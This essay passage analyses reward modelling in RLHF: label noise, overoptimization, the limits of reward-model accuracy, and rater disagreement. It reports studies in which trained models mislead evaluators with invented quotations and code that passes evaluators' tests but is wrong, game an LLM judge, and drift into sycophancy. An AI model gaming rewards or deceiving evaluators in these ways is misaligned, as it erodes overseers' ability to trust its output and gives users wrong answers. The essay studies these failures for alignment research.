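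Random label flips weaken the evidence for length and for substance in roughly the same proportion, so with unlimited data they would not much change how the reward model weighs the two. With limited data, the flips should most affect the features that are hardest to learn. Almost every pair provides evidence about length, but only a few help a reward model learn to recognize a wrong date in a history of Berlin.

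The following example is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose answers differ in substance s and length L, which are unrelated and normally distributed. Both are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and true quality is

$$Q = s + L - \tfrac{1}{4}L^2.$$

Extra length improves an answer up to L = 2 and makes it worse after that. Only about 2% of the starting model's answers are longer than that, so almost all the training pairs fall in the range where length helps. A reward model that gives one fixed weight to substance and another to length fits the clean data best when both weights are 1. Suppose noisy labels cut the weight on substance to half the weight on length.

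The most efficient policy shifts average substance and length in proportion to their weights, and a total shift of k standard deviations uses k²/2 nats. Average quality then changes as follows.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in quality, equal weights | Gain in quality, half weight on substance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 3.66 | 2.17 |
| 18 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 3.31 | −2.07 |

Both reward models' scores rise throughout. With equal weights, quality peaks at 16 nats, so clean labels don't prevent overoptimization. When the weight on substance is halved, quality peaks at 5.6 nats and later drops below its starting level. Both curves follow Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, d(α − βd). Halving the weight lowers α by only 5% but raises β by 60%, so it does little harm at first and much more later.

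A more consistent annotator, such as AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt, would preserve more of the evidence about substance and so delay the peak. Collecting a larger number of noisy labels would do the same. Neither would teach the reward model that very long answers are worse, because it can learn that only from comparisons that include them.

Length can't fully explain AlpacaFarm's human results, since answers there got shorter as quality fell. Other cues could be exploited in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that penalizing length can shift optimization pressure to related cues, most likely flattery and expressions of confidence.

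More data may not remove the reliance on such cues either. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof about DPO for policies that combine features linearly. If longer answers win more often in the training data, or if length correlates with real quality there, such a policy will rely on length even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind.

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add random labels. They take two equally good answers that differ only in a feature such as length and choose the winner by coin toss. A model that scores the longer answer 2 points higher has an average loss of 1.13 on such a pair, while one that scores both equally has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the gap toward zero, which is correct for these pairs. In tests on language models, they needed fewer of these pairs when they chose the ones their method predicted would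 help most.

The effect of random labels thus depends on which pairs receive them. Randomly labeling a right and a wrong answer hides a real difference in quality, but randomly labeling equally good answers of different lengths can teach the model to ignore length. Undecided annotators might help in this way, unless they tend to pick the longer answer when in doubt.

### Why accuracy is a weak guide

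Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it picks the preferred answer in new pairs. If its errors were independent and normally distributed, this would be enough to predict how much of any gain in score is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relationship as an integral, which simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}}.$$

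At 75% accuracy, half of each additional point of score reflects a real gain in quality. At 60% the share is about a tenth, and at 90% about nine tenths. Quality would rise with the score at any accuracy above chance.

When a reward model's errors depend on the answer, it can order most random pairs correctly and still fail under strong optimization. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues, the scores mislead only among the top 8% of answers. The reward model orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, yet strong optimization against it selects answers that are worse than random ones. This happens because random pairs seldom include the very top answers, which are nearly all that strong optimization selects.

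To test the connection, Wen and colleagues trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench, optimized against it with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO, and calculated how much of the possible gain in gold score each policy achieved.

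Higher reward model accuracy generally went with better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which optimizes more aggressively. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different results. When the model trained on unflipped labels was the gold standard, gold scores hardly fell under best-of-n, even though the other models had learned from flipped labels. When a model trained with 15% flips was the gold standard, nearly all of the others caused a noticeable fall. Flipped labels alone therefore didn't guarantee a fall, which depended on how each reward model's errors related to the gold standard's preferences.

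*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs can be misleading if the policy writes different kinds of answers from those in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's answers with answers from the starting model. This raised the rank correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. These answers came from the model before optimization, so they would include few of the unusual answers that strong optimization produces.

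The choice of test pairs mattered more. Accuracy better predicted the outcome of PPO when the pairs compared some of the best answers with middling ones, and the outcome of best-of-n when they compared middling answers with poor ones. Stronger optimization makes the ranking of the best answers more important, but a standard accuracy test gives those answers no special weight.

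## What disagreement does and does not show about fooling raters

If annotators agree on only 65% of comparisons, it may seem that a language model could easily fool them. But an agreement rate compares annotators with each other, and whether someone has been fooled depends on how their verdict compares with the truth. Let Q be an answer's true quality, H the score that matches the raters' average verdict, and R the reward model's score. Then

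$$R - Q = (R - H) + (H - Q).$$

A policy exploits the reward model when it finds answers whose reward score R is far above the raters' average verdict H. It fools the raters when it finds answers for which H is far above the true quality Q. Disagreement is the spread of individual verdicts around H, and that spread can be wide or narrow whatever the size of H − Q.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, argue that exploiting only the reward model is the less harmful failure, because people who recognize a bad answer can reject it. (Their first author is not the Wen who studied reward model accuracy.)

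### From low agreement to an exploitable reward model

The claim that low agreement makes a reward model easier to exploit assumes that annotators disagree because of random errors, that the developer has too few labels to average these errors out, and that the remaining errors inflate the scores of answers that optimization can reach. When experimenters created these conditions by flipping labels, answer quality often fell sooner or further, as in AlpacaFarm.

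An agreement rate alone doesn't show that the conditions hold, because firm opposing preferences can produce the same rate as carelessness, and a larger dataset can make up for random errors.

### From low agreement to raters who are easy to fool

The claim about people starts from the sound premise that when a comparison has a correct answer, two people who disagree about it can't both be right. If they agree on 63% of such comparisons, one of them is wrong on each of the other 37%, so on average each person mislabels at least 18.5%.

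Even if raters make mistakes on ordinary answers, it does not follow that they make more on answers optimized for approval. Carelessness, for example, lowers agreement but makes raters harder to steer. Suppose a trick raises attentive raters' approval of a wrong answer from 20% to 80%. Among raters who also reverse 20% of their verdicts at random, approval rises only from 32% to 68%. The careless raters approve more wrong answers without the trick, but the trick raises their approval by 36 points instead of 60.

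Simulations can't supply the missing step because they measure only R − H. They treat the judge's verdict as the truth, whether the judge is AlpacaFarm's annotator pool or a fixed reward model, so an answer that fools the judge counts as a success. Even when Dubois and colleagues estimated the bias of their simulated annotators, they used the majority vote of four people as the standard, which made human bias zero by definition.

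AlpacaFarm's human results have the same limitation. Crowdworkers gave the best PPO model a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%, although ChatGPT was much more capable. Dubois and colleagues think this is because they asked ChatGPT for answers under 1,000 characters. Its answers averaged 333 characters, about half the length of the PPO model's. They also say it is unclear whether preference training made answers more factual.

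When the human win rate later fell, crowdworkers were rejecting answers that the reward model scored highly. The fall that defines overoptimization therefore shows that raters noticed a problem. Less noisy labels might even increase the risk of fooling people, because a reward model that predicts raters' choices better also captures more of what persuades them.

### An experiment with known answers

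Wen and colleagues used two tasks in which correctness could be judged independently. In the reading task, a model was given a question about a long passage and two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

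The evaluators were 35 freelancers for the reading task and ten engineering and computer science students for the programming task. The freelancers had three minutes per argument and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

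The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

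RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three setups, but evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows how often two evaluators would disagree about a wrong output if they judged independently and all wrong outputs were equally convincing.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved | Disagreement on wrong outputs (calculated) |
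|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 48% → 45% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 50% → 42% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 42% → 50% |

The approval rates for wrong outputs come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each setup had roughly 100 such questions, so each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators also didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540).

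On a reading question about the effects of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of statistics. An evaluator cited those quotations as the reason for agreeing. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

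The programming result shows that people can be fooled even when the training signal contains no disagreement. The reward was a fixed pair of easy tests for each problem, with no annotators involved. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less when the reward was full correctness instead. The easy tests led to a larger rise because they missed many of the same errors as the evaluators.

Wen and colleagues hardly measured agreement among their evaluators. They report a correlation of 0.63 between evaluators for programming, which they used to check that their reward resembled human judgment, but no figure for reading. They also don't compare agreement before and after training. By the calculation in the table, agreement could have risen or fallen, because disagreement is highest when half of the raters are fooled and drops to zero when all of them are.

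A 2026 follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions how natural these results are. It found that the training code had cut the reading passages short. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was too short to determine the correct answer for 86% to 88% of questions. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and could earn more reward only by arguing more convincingly.

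Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setup with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original decline.

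The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but the critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. The original team replies in the same post that truncation is common in training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer.

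The critics did not repeat the human evaluation. Their findings cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but the original evaluators had the full passages and still approved more wrong answers after the model's training.

### The case for treating disagreement as a warning

There is a good argument that people are easiest to persuade where they disagree. They tend to disagree when answers are close in quality or hard to check, and in those cases presentation can decide the verdict. The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. Suppose a share p of raters would choose the worse answer, and persuasive wording adds s to its score. For small s, the share rises by about

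$$p(1-p)\,s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D\,s,$$

where D = 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two raters disagree about that comparison. The effect of a small nudge is thus proportional to disagreement. With s = 1, a 50% share rises to 73%, while a 5% share rises only to 12.5%.

Psychology offers some support. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that people often construct preferences from whatever is salient, so they choose differently when an outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". In experiments that swapped people's moral and political opinions, participants noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps, compared with 9% in *Aligning to Illusions*. Participants probably held those opinions more firmly than people hold views on chatbot answers.

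*Aligning to Illusions* also reports that language models accepted a false account of their own choice more often when their preference was "weak". But a preference counted as weak if the model had chosen the answer that human annotators rejected, and that doesn't show the model was uncertain. Wen and colleagues' results also fit the argument, since approval of wrong outputs rose more on the reading task, where evaluators made more mistakes to begin with. However, the two tasks differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

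The argument assumes that individual raters are undecided, but two groups with firm, opposing preferences can produce the same split and may not respond to wording at all. It also holds only for small nudges. With s = 5, a 50% share rises to 99% and a 5% share to 89%, so the disputed comparison shifts by 49 points and the one on which raters had nearly all agreed shifts by 84. An invented quotation that appears to settle a question could have an effect this large.

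To test whether raters are easiest to persuade on questions where they disagree, researchers would need questions with known answers and several raters for each, some of whom judge the same answers twice. They would first measure disagreement on ordinary answers, then show new raters optimized answers to the same questions. If the hypothesis is right, approval of wrong answers should rise most on the questions that divided the first group, especially those on which individual raters changed their minds. Including correct answers from the optimized model would show whether the new raters were worse at telling right from wrong or just approved more of everything.

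A separate experiment could test whether label noise itself makes a policy more or less likely to fool people. Researchers would train one policy on clean labels and another on noisy ones, then have people judge both policies' responses to questions with known answers.

Both experiments would need fairly many questions. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared human agreement on 50 items with a misleading image and 50 with an image that fit. Agreement on the misleading items was about 8 points lower in one group of three annotators and unchanged in another. With 50 items of each kind, the study could detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Detecting an 8-point difference would take roughly 175 of each.

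### Why high agreement does not make either judge safe

High agreement would be reassuring only if raters made their mistakes independently. Agreement rates set a minimum for the number of errors but no maximum, because raters who share a bias can agree on every comparison and still be wrong about many of them.

Length and formatting are the obvious candidates for a bias shared by simulated and human annotators. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time and answers with lists 63% of the time, close to the crowdworkers' 62% and 69%. AlpacaFarm presents this as a success, since the simulator is supposed to match people's preferences. But neither group would be a good check on a policy that added unhelpful length or lists.

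Perfectly consistent labels can still be exploited. If a rule always picks the longer answer, its labels never conflict and a reward model could learn it almost perfectly, but any policy could win by padding its answers.

Real language model judges show a milder version of this problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four of them to rate answers overall and on criteria including style and correctness. For all four, the style rating predicted the overall rating almost perfectly. The researchers then altered every answer from one model and had a language model judge the altered answers. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

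A policy can also exploit such a judge without a separately trained reward model in between. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when a language model evaluator answered "Yes" to questions about its solutions. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that still got a "Yes". Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

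When raters share a bias, higher agreement can make the outcome worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. The paper proves that if raters favor endorsing the belief on average, light optimization makes a model endorse it more often, even with unlimited, error-free data about the raters' preferences. The average is over log-odds, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for endorsement.

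For example, suppose that before training, a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time and corrects it the rest of the time. Suppose also that raters find all endorsing answers equally appealing, and all correcting answers equally appealing. If 55% of raters prefer endorsement, two raters agree on 50.5% of comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting answer. With a KL penalty of $\beta$ = 0.1, the ideal optimized policy endorses the belief 65% of the time. If 95% of raters prefer endorsement, agreement rises to 90.5%, and the policy endorses the belief almost every time.

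Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found that, for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that endorsed the user's claim scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Best-of-n sampling increased endorsement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. They suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because people may favor answers that match their own misconceptions. An independent labeler might disagree with the prompt's author more often and still be closer to the truth.

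Much of the agreement between raters can come from something other than correctness, as it seems to have done among the programming evaluators of Wen and colleagues. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct. If correctness had been the only thing linking their verdicts, the correlation between two evaluators would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The measured correlation was 0.63, so the evaluators had much more in common, assuming that both figures come from similar sets of programs. They may have spotted the same obvious bugs, but they probably also wrote similar simple tests and missed the same errors. The reward based on the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, so it predicted their approval better than correctness did.
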